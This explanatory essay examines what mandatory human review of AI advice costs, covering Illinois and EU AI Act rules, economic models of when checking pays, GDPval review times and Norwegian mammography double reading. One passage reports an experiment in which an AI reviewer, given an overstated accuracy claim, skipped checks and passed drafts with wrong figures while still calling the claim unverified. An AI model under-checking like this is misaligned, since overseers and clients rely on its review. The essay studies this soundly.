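# The Cost of Requiring Human Review of AI Advice

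## What human review requirements ask for

Human review of AI advice means that a qualified person, such as a doctor, therapist or lawyer, checks what an AI system recommends to a patient or client. Many laws and professional rules now require some form of review. The reviewer's duties vary a lot from one rule to another, and most of the cost depends on those duties.

In Illinois, a psychologist who uses an AI system to draft treatment plans for people with panic attacks must not let it generate a plan "without review and approval", and bears full responsibility for its output. Both rules come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. Approval by a qualified person who then answers for the advice is usually called sign-off.

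Here the sign-off is given through prior review, in which a person checks each piece of AI advice before it is released. Suppose, for illustration, that the clinic produces 1,000 plans a month and that reading each one carefully takes ten minutes. Prior review then takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, and every patient waits for their plan to be reviewed.

Other arrangements reduce the psychologist's hours or the patient's wait, though Illinois would not accept them for treatment plans. Under retrospective review, the patient gets the plan at once and the psychologist reads it afterwards. This removes the wait but takes the psychologist just as long, and a mistake may do harm before anyone sees it. In a sampling audit, the psychologist reads a random share of the plans. Reading 50 of the 1,000 takes about eight hours and lets the clinic estimate how often the system goes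 wrong, but nearly all the individual mistakes become escaped errors, meaning errors that reach the user despite any review. Selective review sends a person only the cases that look risky or uncertain, such as every patient who mentions suicide. If a fifth of the cases qualify, the reading takes 33 hours, and the protection depends on how well the cases are sorted. In live monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs and can step in or shut it down, but does not approve each answer.

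### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers far more systems than the Illinois statute but requires less of the reviewer. Its oversight rule, Article 14, applies to systems the act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. The act's list of high-risk uses does not include legal, tax or investment advice that a chatbot gives directly to a consumer.

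The European Commission's *Article 14* obliges providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. These requirements concern the ability to intervene, and none of them obliges a person to read every output. The oversight measures need only be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

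The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, which doubles the labour of review. But one of the two may be the system's own operator, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

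As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Systems on the market before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

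It is also unclear how compliance will be checked. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. The choice affects safety as well as cost, because a firm can satisfy a checklist even if its reviewer never catches an error.

### American states and the professions

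US state laws rely much more on the individual professional. Besides requiring approval of treatment plans, Illinois bars therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients at all, and bars companies from offering therapy that no licensed person conducts. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. This effectively bans therapy chatbots, since no therapist could approve a live conversation line by line. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy remains legal.

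Nevada reaches a similar result through licensing. Its law, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, forbids AI services that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". Five more states enacted restrictions on AI therapy in 2026, most of them relying on the states' power to license professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Utah, by contrast, allows therapy chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

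Licensing laws of this sort are much older than AI. They reserve diagnosis, prescribing and legal advice for licensed people, and they generally don't specify how to review a machine's output. AI output in these fields can therefore be used only if a licensed person adopts it case by case. Professional standards mostly govern how closely that person reads it. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that legislators are now considering AI provisions of this type for nursing and legal services too. Utah has instead loosened its requirements with a waiver for some AI prescription renewals.

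Some states have specific rules for insurance decisions and clinical records. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI, but only a physician or other qualified clinician may decide to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law thus requires selective review, since approvals do not need a person. Texas requires more review. Under its Senate Bill 1188, of 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review all the records it creates.

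For lawyers, the duty to verify comes mainly from general rules of conduct. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, says that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might need only to skim a list of ideas for a negotiation. A court filing needs more checking, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs one certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In practice, the lawyer has to look up every case the AI cites.

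### What legislators expected oversight to cost

The European Commission estimated the cost of these duties when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the cost to businesses at a one-off €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements, a recurring €5,000 to €8,000, and €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the recurring sum is the yearly cost of the time a system's users spend on oversight, where the use calls for it.

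The figures draw on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank, wrote with two consultancies. They used the Standard Cost Model, a method that estimates how much staff time a new rule takes up and prices it. They worked out the cost for one "AI unit", meaning €170,000 worth of AI system, and scaled up:

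total compliance cost = (value of the European AI market ÷ value of one AI unit) × cost per AI unit

The study did not distinguish firms that build AI from firms that use it, and it projected costs in a straight line. It left out hassle, which is harder to measure.

The formula bases the cost of human review on the money spent on AI and ignores the number of cases the AI handles. A €170,000 system has the same estimated oversight cost whether it advises 100 people a year or a million. This may be a fair approximation for Article 14, which requires people who are able to step in, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of prior review. At an assumed €60 an hour, the Commission's range of €5,000 to €8,000 pays for 83 to 133 hours a year, enough to read 500 to 800 of the 12,000 treatment plans the Illinois clinic produces. Reading them all would cost €120,000, fifteen times the top of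 the range.

People have also misread these numbers in the other direction. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the study's headline figure, 17% of total AI investment, or about €29,000 on a €170,000 unit. That figure covers all the requirements, including oversight. A lobby group's paper based on the study led to headlines about a $36 billion cost to the European economy, and CEPS (2021) published a correction. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, note that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment, so the two sets of figures should not be merged.

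The European Commission expected the burden to be modest. Its impact assessment called the proposed requirements, including oversight, "already state-of-the-art for many diligent business operators". If so, much of the cost of oversight existed before the law. But neither document estimated how requiring a professional to approve each piece of advice would affect its price or supply. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* similarly criticizes the study for counting only compliance costs and ignoring, among other things, how far firms would pass them on to consumers.

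### The dispute over requiring an expert

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against routine expert review. In an interview with Michigan Law, he gives the example of a tool that does work that would otherwise need an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist must double-check its answers, he says, "you just lost the value of the tool". Places without a specialist have the most to gain from such a tool, but they cannot supply the reviewer.

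Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, discusses guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2022. Software that merely informs a physician could escape regulation as a medical device, provided the physician had enough information to evaluate its recommendations. The agency was in effect assuming that the physician would also have the time and training to do so, and Price doubts that the typical clinician has both. He also notes that people want different things from a human reviewer. Designers may want accuracy, patients may want dignity or someone on their side, and physicians may want to stay in charge. If a rule doesn't specify the reviewer's purpose, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer is fulfilling it.

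Price would replace prior review with two checks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. Regulators would test systems with minimal clinician oversight before approval, and experts would then spot-check random samples in use.

The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, starts from cost and ends up close by. The Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI* argues that AI which merely speeds up clinicians may save patients little, because insurers fix payment rates in advance and providers have no reason to ask for less. Care without a clinician removes the expense itself. Paragon would therefore bar regulators from requiring a clinician's involvement once a system has shown that

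- its accuracy, or its patients' outcomes, at least match the average for clinicians doing the same job;
- it adds no health risk compared with a clinician doing that job;
- patients can understand its output and act on it without a physician's explanation.

The comparison with the average clinician is debatable because the right standard depends on whom the patient would otherwise have seen. An average machine is worse than an excellent specialist, but even a machine well below average might help a patient who would have seen nobody. Paragon's criteria would still require a clinician to review that machine's advice.

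Defenders of review reply that a system can pass a test and still be unsafe in use. Price's own work describes an algorithm for spotting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital rather than of the patients. I doubt that this example favours prior review, though. A clinician who reads one case at a time can't easily notice that a system has got worse overall, whereas an audit is designed to detect that. Reviewing each case is easier to justify where the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as what the patient said on the way out.

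Their other argument is accountability, since sign-off gives an injured patient or client a named person who answers for the advice. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that handing the checking to a second AI does not solve this, because someone must check that AI too, and a person who approves advice because the second AI approved it "certifies what has not been reviewed". But the same objection applies to an exhausted human with 200 plans to approve in a morning. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame without having real control. Making the company that supplies the AI liable could give the patient someone to hold responsible without requiring a reviewer in every case.

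Both camps have to account for people who go around the rules. The head of the chatbot company Earkick told Newsday that millions already rely on such tools and will not give them up. Earkick's head has an obvious interest in saying so, but if reviewed advice is slow or expensive, some people will use unreviewed advice instead. An assessment of the requirement should include what happens to them.

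### Three tests of viability

A review requirement is viable only if the cost per case is bearable, enough reviewers exist, and the errors they catch justify the cost.

The cost per case is the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly cost, plus whatever the delay costs the person waiting. For the Illinois clinic, that is €10 a plan, not counting delay. This is small compared with the price of a course of psychotherapy, but an automated answer costs only a few cents to produce, so review would account for nearly all of its cost, and a free service could not afford it.

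For the supply of reviewers, Naito gives a simple condition: V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time that one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. When the left side outgrows the right, some outputs go unread or all of them get a quicker look. Hiring helps less than one might expect. If capacity is fixed at s times the present load, and the load grows at a yearly rate g, it overtakes capacity after

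t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers gains only 2.6 years. Naito presents this as theory, without measured values, and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, because the caseload limits the volume there. The theory covers court filings because anyone can submit more of them, and an advice app open to the public seems closer to that case than to the hospital.

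The value of the errors caught depends on how often the AI is wrong (p), the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects (the catch rate, d), and the harm that each correction prevents (H). Review pays for itself when p × d × H, minus any harm from reviewers changing correct advice to wrong advice, exceeds the cost per case. Suppose 2% of the clinic's plans contain an error, the psychologist catches half of them, and each catch prevents €1,000 of harm. The benefit is then €10 a plan, which equals the cost. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the benefit drops to €2.50, but the psychologist's ten-minute review still costs €10.

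## Economic models of when checking pays

The Illinois psychologist spent ten minutes on every plan, whether the AI was wrong in 2% of cases or 0.5%. A reviewer who could choose would check drafts from an unreliable system more carefully and might skip those from a very good one. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long the reviewer should look. The mathematics comes from search theory, which analysts working for the US Navy developed in the 1940s. The longer you look for something, the more likely you are to find it, but each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

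### The checking model

The model measures effort and harm in minutes of work. A draft is wrong with probability q. If it contains an error, finding the error takes κ (kappa) minutes on average and repairing it takes another R minutes. An undetected error takes up c minutes of somebody's time later. The value of c must also include any harm to a patient or client, converted to minutes at the reviewer's hourly cost. At €60 an hour, €1,000 of harm equals 1,000 minutes.

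A reviewer who looks for t minutes finds an existing error with probability

s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ).

This is the catch rate, and it now depends on effort. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer catches 63% of errors by looking for five minutes, 86% by looking for ten and 95% by looking for fifteen. The expected total cost of a case is the checking time, plus the repair or the later damage if the draft was wrong:

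t + q × [s(t) × R + (1 − s(t)) × c].

Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it cuts the expected losses by more than a minute. The first minute is the most productive. At that point the reviewer finds an error at a rate of q/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R. Checking therefore pays only if q × (c − R) ÷ κ is greater than one, which gives the threshold:

q > κ ÷ (c − R).

Above the threshold, the return on each further minute shrinks by the factor e^(−t/κ). The reviewer should stop once it has fallen to one minute saved per minute spent, which happens at

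t = κ × ln(q × (c − R) ÷ κ).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, and a system with a lower error rate isn't worth checking. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer should spend about nine minutes and will catch 83% of the errors. The expected total is 14 minutes a case, compared with 30 if nobody checks.

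When the error rate is above the threshold, a more accurate AI system saves the reviewer time but does not make the advice any safer, because the reviewer rationally spends less time checking. At a 30% error rate, the best check takes 18 minutes, and the errors that escape it amount to 0.85% of all cases. At 5%, the best check takes nine minutes and the same share escapes. Safety improves only when the error rate drops below the threshold or checking gets easier. If the AI links each claim to its source and this halves κ to two and a half minutes, the escaped errors also halve, to 0.42%, and the best checking time at a 5% error rate falls from nine minutes to six. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act encourages easier checking by requiring that overseers be able to interpret a system's output.

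The model assumes that a reviewer who looks for long enough finds every error. Real reviewers miss some errors however long they look, for instance because the relevant fact is not in the file. If only a share h of errors can be found, the threshold rises to κ ÷ (h × (c − R)). With h at one half, it doubles to 1.7%. At a 5% error rate, the best check then takes only five and a half minutes and misses errors in 3.3% of cases. That share also no longer stays constant as the AI improves. The value of h for human reviewers has to come from the experiments on catch rates.

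Lijo also assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that reviewers raise no false alarms. The exact formulas also depend on the search law. For example, if the reviewer stops at the first error found, errors escape in 0.84% of cases when the error rate is 2% and in 0.60% when it is 30%, so the share falls, but not by much.

### Why a fixed rule misallocates effort

In this example, a rule of ten minutes per case is optimal only when the AI is wrong in about 6.3% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, ten minutes of checking prevents losses worth two and a half minutes, so the rule wastes more than seven minutes per case. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, ten minutes is too short and leaves errors in 4.1% of cases, nearly five times the share that the optimal, longer check would leave.

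Most services handle both sorts of case. Suppose that 900 of the clinic's 1,000 monthly plans are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 are complicated, with an error rate of 30%. The ten-minute rule takes 10,000 minutes and leaves 4.7 errors. Skipping the routine plans and spending 18 minutes on each complicated one takes about 1,800 minutes and leaves 5.3 errors. The clinic saves more than four-fifths of the labour and misses less than one additional error a month. This assumes that somebody can tell the two groups apart, which is the hard part of selective review.

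The stakes matter as much as the error rate. The threshold in the example rises to 10% if an escaped error causes a loss of only one hour, and falls to 0.08% if the loss is 100 hours. The American Bar Association's advice to lawyers is consistent with this, since it ties the amount of checking to the task. The Texas rule requires practitioners to review all the AI records they create for diagnosis, regardless of the task, although it does not fix how long they must look.

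A fixed rule has the advantage that an inspector can verify compliance, whereas the flexible one depends on the reviewer knowing q.

### What happens when the reviewer trusts the AI too much

In Lijo's example, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, so they check each case for less than a minute instead of twelve and let through ten times as many errors. This reduces the reviewer's working time by 12 minutes a case, but the total loss, including later damage, rises by 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake does much less harm, since a reviewer who believes that a 1% error rate is 10% wastes about seven minutes. It therefore makes sense to check too much at first when nobody knows how good a system is.

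Lijo tested the effect of over-trust in an experiment with AI reviewers and no human participants. One AI model drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and the experimenter planted a wrong figure in some of them. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the drafts and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Looking up all nine lines therefore saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

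When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer followed the incentives crudely, looking up either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it looked up every line in all of them. Partial checks would have been worthwhile in between, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

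In the over-trust condition, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. Under the time values in the instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the mistake, so all the remaining errors came from reviews that never looked at such a line.

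In another condition, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

The result supports the model's logic but is weak evidence about doctors or lawyers, who get tired and whose instructions don't state the cost of an error. It is directly relevant to firms that use one AI to check another, because a supplier's overstated accuracy figure could stop the checking.

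### How many clean audits are enough

Auditing a sample gives an estimate of the error rate, q. The chance that n independent audits all find no errors is (1 − q)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/q, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n audits find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Lijo calculates that certifying the example's threshold of 0.85% takes 352 clean audits, all on the same kind of task. The audits have to be thorough, and with κ at five minutes, catching 99% of errors takes 23 minutes a case. All 352 would take the Illinois clinic 135 hours, less than the 167 hours it spends on prior review every month.

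This test often fails systems that should pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% should pass, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. A system with an error rate of 0.1% has a 70% chance. If one error turns up, the clinic needs about 560 audits in total to show the same thing. If the auditors miss half the errors, it needs about 700 audits with no errors found. A new version of the AI is, strictly speaking, a new system, so the clinic has to start the count again.

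High stakes make certification much harder. If an escaped error results in a loss of 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.008%, and it takes about 36,000 clean audits to show that a system meets it. The clinic produces 12,000 plans a year, so a single practice could not audit that many cases in a reasonable time, though a national service could.

Lijo's own experiment is a small example in which audits justified dropping review. Apart from the planted errors, the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%, less than the 4.5% at which checking would have been worthwhile. Having the second model review the drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having it write the briefs alone, without improving the results.

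### Review time as a ceiling on savings

So far the reviewer has only had to repair errors. In many professions, a bad enough draft means doing the work again from scratch. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put a price on this. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI on work tasks from 44 occupations, written by experienced professionals whose former employers include large law firms and banks. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The paper's formula for the expected cost of a task is

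model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × cost of human work,

where w is the share of tasks on which the AI's work is good enough. The expert pays for the review every time and redoes the work when the draft fails.

On the 220 tasks the company published, human experts needed 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the work at most 3.7 times faster (404 ÷ 109). GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes a task, which was 90 times faster than the expert, and had a w of 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that, with review and rework included, using GPT-5 made the work 1.12 times faster.

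That result dates from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 wins or ties against the human expert 84.9% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 does so 80.3% of the time. The older 39% appears to count ties as well, because CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports 38.8% for GPT-5 on that basis. With the other inputs unchanged, the gain works out to 2.3-fold for GPT-5.5 and 2.1-fold for Opus 4.7. OpenAI published no GDPval figure for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

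Review took 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and takes 62% with GPT-5.5. Further model improvements can now save at most the time still spent on rework, and most of the remaining potential savings are in review.

The 109 minutes may be a poor guide to sign-off, however. It is the time graders took the first time they saw a task, while comparing at least two pieces of work and writing detailed reasons for their ranking. A lawyer who knows the client and has one draft to approve could be much quicker. The same lawyer could also be slower, because a grader does not have to answer for the result. The speed-up depends heavily on this figure:

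| Review time per task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Perfect, instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 13.5-fold |
| 109 minutes | 1.1-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 218 minutes | 0.9-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

The success rate depends just as much on the kind of work. If review takes 109 minutes, the AI has to succeed on at least 28% of tasks to save any time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much lower rates on real freelance projects such as architecture, video and web apps. GPT-5.5 produced acceptable work on 6.3% of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 15.8%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and involve no conversation,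 so they are closer to drafting a contract from a complete file than to advising a client who leaves things out.

The formula also assumes that review catches every failure, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. In a sample of GPT-5's failures, graders rated about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That would be nearly 2% of all its outputs. The most common failure was usable work that was weaker than the expert's, and a reviewer might approve much of it rather than start again.

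### Whether human checking stays expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the gap between producing and checking to keep widening. In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience.

The middle term is brief for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but can last years for an investment. More experienced experts judge faster, but verification by the best people costs more if their pay rises faster than their speed. A firm can use AI safely on a task only if automation is cheaper than human labour and verification fits within the budget. Where automation is cheap but verification exceeds the budget, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use the AI without checking its output.

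They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks they learn from. Experts who correct an AI's output also produce the data that trains their replacement. Both effects would tighten the capacity limit in Naito's condition, V × L ≤ C. Licensed professions have some protection from the loss of training, since a licence usually requires supervised practice.

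The paper is theoretical and does not measure the cost of verification over time. GDPval's figures support part of the argument. Review cost $86 a task on average, more than 100 times as much as GPT-5's draft, which cost less than a dollar. But the claim that checking will *stay* expensive rests on the formula, which has no term for how often the AI is wrong. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the waiting time because the expert remains responsible for an undetected error until the truth comes out. That risk should shrink as errors become rarer. Lijo's model includes this effect, with each tenfold fall in the error rate cutting the best checking time by eleven and a half minutes, until it reaches zero. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the only effect of reliability is to lower the amount firms are willing to spend.

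AI could also make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues allow for this but warn that a checker built like the system it checks may miss the same errors, making verification look better than it is. Early evidence on how often this happens is mixed. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. But agreeing about which of two documents is better is easier than spotting a dangerous sentence. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer corrected every error it looked up, even though both models came from the same company. However, the experimenter had planted those errors, so the result is weak evidence about mistakes that both models would naturally make.

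The assumption therefore looks strongest for advice whose results take months or years to appear, such as psychotherapy or retirement planning. It looks weak for claims that can be checked against a document. For example, a paralegal or a program can find out with a quick search whether a cited case exists.

### When a mandate is justified

The checking model adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A company deciding whether to employ reviewers counts only its own share, θ (theta), so its threshold for checking is κ ÷ (θ × c − R).

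With Lijo's numbers, a company that bears a tenth of the damage will not check its advice unless more than 10% of it is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, it releases everything unread and saves nine minutes a case, while its users lose about 22 minutes. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Externalities are the main economic justification for compulsory review, because they can make it rational for a company to skip checks that would be worthwhile overall.

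In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who had the AI and some training in using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the AI, but only 60% of their answers were correct, compared with 84.5%. Lijo calculates that the time saved for the consultant was worth the extra wrong answers for the client only if each one took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

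Catalini and colleagues add two reasons why markets provide too little verification. First, a firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that also benefit its competitors, so even a firm that paid for all its own errors would check less than is best for society. Second, if buyers can't tell checked advice from unchecked, a firm that checks can't charge extra for it and loses customers to cheaper firms that don't.

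The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for consumer advice whose harm is hard to trace, such as a free chatbot's suggestion to stop taking a medicine. It is weaker for court filings, because opposing lawyers look for false citations and judges can punish the person who signed, so the lawyer already bears much of the harm from a mistake. There is no case for a mandate once the error rate is so low that compulsory review costs society more than the harm it prevents.

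It is easier to mandate a review than to mandate effort. If a company bears only a tenth of the damage, the reviewer it employs has a strong incentive to approve each case in seconds. *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain* (Dranove and Garthwaite, 2024) recounts American medicine's experience with mandated review. In 1972 Congress set up panels of local physicians to review their colleagues' decisions. The panels had no real power to punish and changed little, and the organizations that replaced them in 1982 did hardly better. Private insurers then refused to pay for treatment that failed their reviewers' criteria. This affected decisions, but it provoked a political backlash, and researchers found no consistent savings. By the early 2000s the insurers had made their reviews advisory. This history suggests that review without consequences achieves little.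 It does not show that reviewing AI would fail to catch errors, because these programmes aimed mainly to cut unnecessary treatment.

### Liability and insurance as alternatives

Liability changes θ directly. If the company has to pay for all the damage its advice causes, its threshold becomes the right one for society, and it will choose the nine-minute check at a 5% error rate and no check at 0.5%. Only the company, not the regulator, needs to know κ, q and c in advance, and it has good reason to find them out.

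In practice, the company bears only part of the damage it causes (θ < 1). If only one in ten injured patients wins compensation, the company bears a tenth of the damage even under the strictest liability law. A start-up with no assets bears even less. Prior review keeps an advantage over liability in these cases and where harm is irreversible and money is a poor remedy.

Liability also matters. Sign-off puts the burden on the professional, and Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* shows how this can distort medical decisions. In their model, which they did not test on data, a physician chooses between a standard and a non-standard treatment. Following the standard protects the physician from being sued. If an AI recommends the standard treatment and the physician departs from it, any harm to the patient becomes harder to defend in court.

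The physician in the model uses the AI where it adds least. In clear-cut cases, the AI is unlikely to disagree, and the physician can bill for using it. In some uncertain cases, where a second opinion would be valuable, the physician avoids consulting it because its advice could become evidence against them. A more accurate AI can make this worse, because ignoring it becomes riskier. Dai and Singh also examine a rule that would make the AI's recommendation the legal standard, and find that it reduces misuse for some patients and increases it for others. The model should also apply to lawyers and financial advisers wherever following customary practice protects them from claims.

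Making the company liable avoids that problem, and compulsory insurance covers damages the company can't pay. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to eventually sell AI advice with a guarantee and compete on how cheaply they can insure it. At €60 an hour, the expected damage in Lijo's example is €30 a case without review and €5 with it, when 5% of drafts are wrong. If an insurer charged these amounts as premiums, the company would save €25 by buying a €9 check. At an error rate of 0.5%, the expected damage without review is €3, so the company would skip the check and pay the premium.

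This works only if the premium follows the measured error rate. If an insurer charged every company the same, careless companies would pay no more than careful ones, which would remove the incentive to check. Like liability, insurance also misses harm that is never traced. Underwriting favours firms with large reserves, so Catalini and colleagues predict that a few big underwriters will dominate the market.

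A large organization can, however, spread the auditing across many sites. When an error that gets past review causes a loss of 1,000 hours and certification requires 36,000 cases without an error, an insurer covering 1,000 clinics that use the same system for the same task would need only 36 cases from each.

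## Time and wage records from radiology double reading

Radiologists have checked one another's work since the mass X-ray screening for tuberculosis in the 1940s, and their software often logs how long the checks take. Geijer and Geijer (2018) recount in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* that researchers in that period compared four kinds of film and found that results varied more between readers than between kinds of film. The researchers recommended that at least two people read every film independently.

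### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening in much of Europe still uses double reading, in which two radiologists independently interpret each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). In Norway, each radiologist scores both breasts from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If every score is 1, the woman gets the all-clear. If either radiologist gives a 2 or higher, two or three radiologists hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening* describes a similar procedure in Denmark and Spain, with a third radiologist assessing disagreements.

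Radiology double reading is probably the longest-running large case of routine second review by an expert. Denmark's screening programme began in one municipality in 1991, and Norway's began in 1996. The reviewers also have a lot of practice. The median Norwegian reader interpreted 4,492 examinations a year between 1996 and 2016, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*.

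In double reading, the second radiologist repeats the whole task, so the second reading takes about as long as the first. A psychologist approving an AI's treatment plan instead starts from a finished draft, which may reduce the time and cost of review but may also sway their judgement.

### The Norwegian time study

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses 2024 reading times from the Norwegian screening database. Reading time ran from when a radiologist opened a woman's examination until they entered a score. The longest was 4 hours and 47 minutes, presumably because the radiologist forgot to log out. Excluding readings over ten minutes left 438,484, with a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds.

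Hovda and colleagues rounded the measured mean of 41 seconds per reading up to one minute, to allow for work not included in the recorded times. Norway carried out 247,122 examinations that year, so reading each one twice at that rate took about 8,240 hours. This is 6.5 person-years, assuming a seven-hour day and 180 working days a year after training, meetings, breaks and sick leave. It is 9% of the working time of the country's breast radiologists, who fill 70.7 full-time posts and also examine women with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of this time, about 3.3 person-years, or only 2.2 if each reading took 41 seconds.

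Reading took two of the 4.8 minutes of radiologist time spent per woman screened. The rest went on consensus meetings and recalls. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a consensus meeting, and Hovda and colleagues counted each of these as five minutes for an average of two and a half radiologists. The programme recalled 3.2% of women, and each recall took a radiologist about an hour, based on the centres' schedules.

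A small rise in the recall rate can therefore cancel the saving. Removing one reader saves one minute per examination and a recall takes 60 minutes, so one additional recall for every 60 women offsets the time saved. The break-even recall rate is about 4.9%, or 4.3% if a reading takes 41 seconds instead of a minute. The table combines the study's recall scenarios with the removal of one reader.

| Recall rate | Recall work, person-years | Net change in radiologists' time, person-years |
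|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.9 | −5.6 |
| 3.2% (actual) | 6.3 | −3.3 |
| 4.5% | 8.8 | −0.7 |
| 5.5% | 10.8 | +1.2 |

The last row is pessimistic, since Hovda and colleagues judge from trials of AI-supported reading so far that recalls stay level or rise modestly. Some extra recalls also find cancers. But only 0.63% of examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, so about four in five recalled women did not have cancer. Their follow-up took around five person-years, more than the entire second reading took.

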